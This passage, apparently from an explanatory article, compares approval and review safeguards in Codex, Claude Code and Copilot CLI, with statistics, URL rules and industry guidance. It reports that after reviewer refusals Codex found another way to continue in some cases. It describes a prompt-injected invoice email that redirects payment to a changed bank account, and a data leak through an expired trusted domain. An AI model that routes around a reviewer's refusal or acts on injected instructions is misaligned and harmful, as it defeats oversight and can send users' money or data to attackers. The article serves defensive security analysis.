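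The user can answer the requests or pass them to Auto-review, a separate agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this agent sees relevant tool results as well as the user's messages. If a company connected a payment tool that needed approval, the agent could notice that 7731 came from an email and that the directory lists 2046. But it would also read the email's claim that the supplier has changed banks, and might believe it. Claude Code's classifier avoids that risk because it doesn't see tool results, but this also means it can't use them to notice the mismatch.

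*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

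In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's instructions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when they involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletion and tampering lowered that rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses minor. These rates exclude actions that Codex already permits without sending them to Auto-review, and an attack can also succeed through one of those.

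If Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer checks it again. Copilot CLI approvals can be much broader. If the user approves `rm ./this-file.txt` for the rest of the session, Copilot can then run any `rm` command, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

In manual mode, Copilot CLI allows read-only actions and asks before most others. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a rule that denies a tool overrides every saved approval. In assisted mode, a language model approves requests it classifies as safe and leaves the rest to the user or to existing rules. A third mode allows everything. GitHub gives no error rates for assisted mode, so we can't compare its accuracy with that of auto mode or Auto-review.

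### Rules about web addresses

Several products restrict which web addresses an agent may open, because an address can carry private data out. Copilot CLI asks before opening any address the user hasn't already approved. It looks for addresses in the text of commands, so it can miss one that a command reads from a file or builds from pieces. Codex asks for approval when its browser visits a new site. OpenAI's staff run Codex with a list of expected destinations, and unfamiliar ones require approval.

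These rules depend on the destination, regardless of who suggested it. They would still help against the attacks that got past AttriGuard, which all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website.

Claude Code comes closer to a provenance rule. When it controls the Chrome browser, auto mode by default lets it open addresses the user named and trusted internal sites. Addresses the agent found on a web page don't get this default permission. But Claude Code also lets data go to any domain on the company's trusted list, so an expired domain on that list could lead to a data leak, as in ForcedLeak.

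### Professional guidance

In its Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, Meta advises developers to let an agent do no more than two of three things in one session: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends that a person supervise the agent or that some other reliable check validate what it does.

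The invoice agent has all three, so the Rule of Two requires supervision. Like a single label for the whole context, the rule doesn't distinguish a payment to 2046 from one to 7731. But it is much easier to apply, because the developer only has to list what the agent can do.

In September 2026, specialists from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Amazon's cloud business AWS published similar advice, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They warn against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication in one component. They recommend refusing every tool call unless a policy engine allows it, and letting the agent retrieve only what its user may see.

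The guidance states that "the model is never the control". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, where a model decides whether to allow most of the risky actions. Both companies accept part of the point. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, and OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee.

SANS and AWS would have a person review every high-impact action, regardless of the software's confidence level. If a company counts the invoice as high-impact, provenance could help the reviewer decide, but the invoice would still be held for review.
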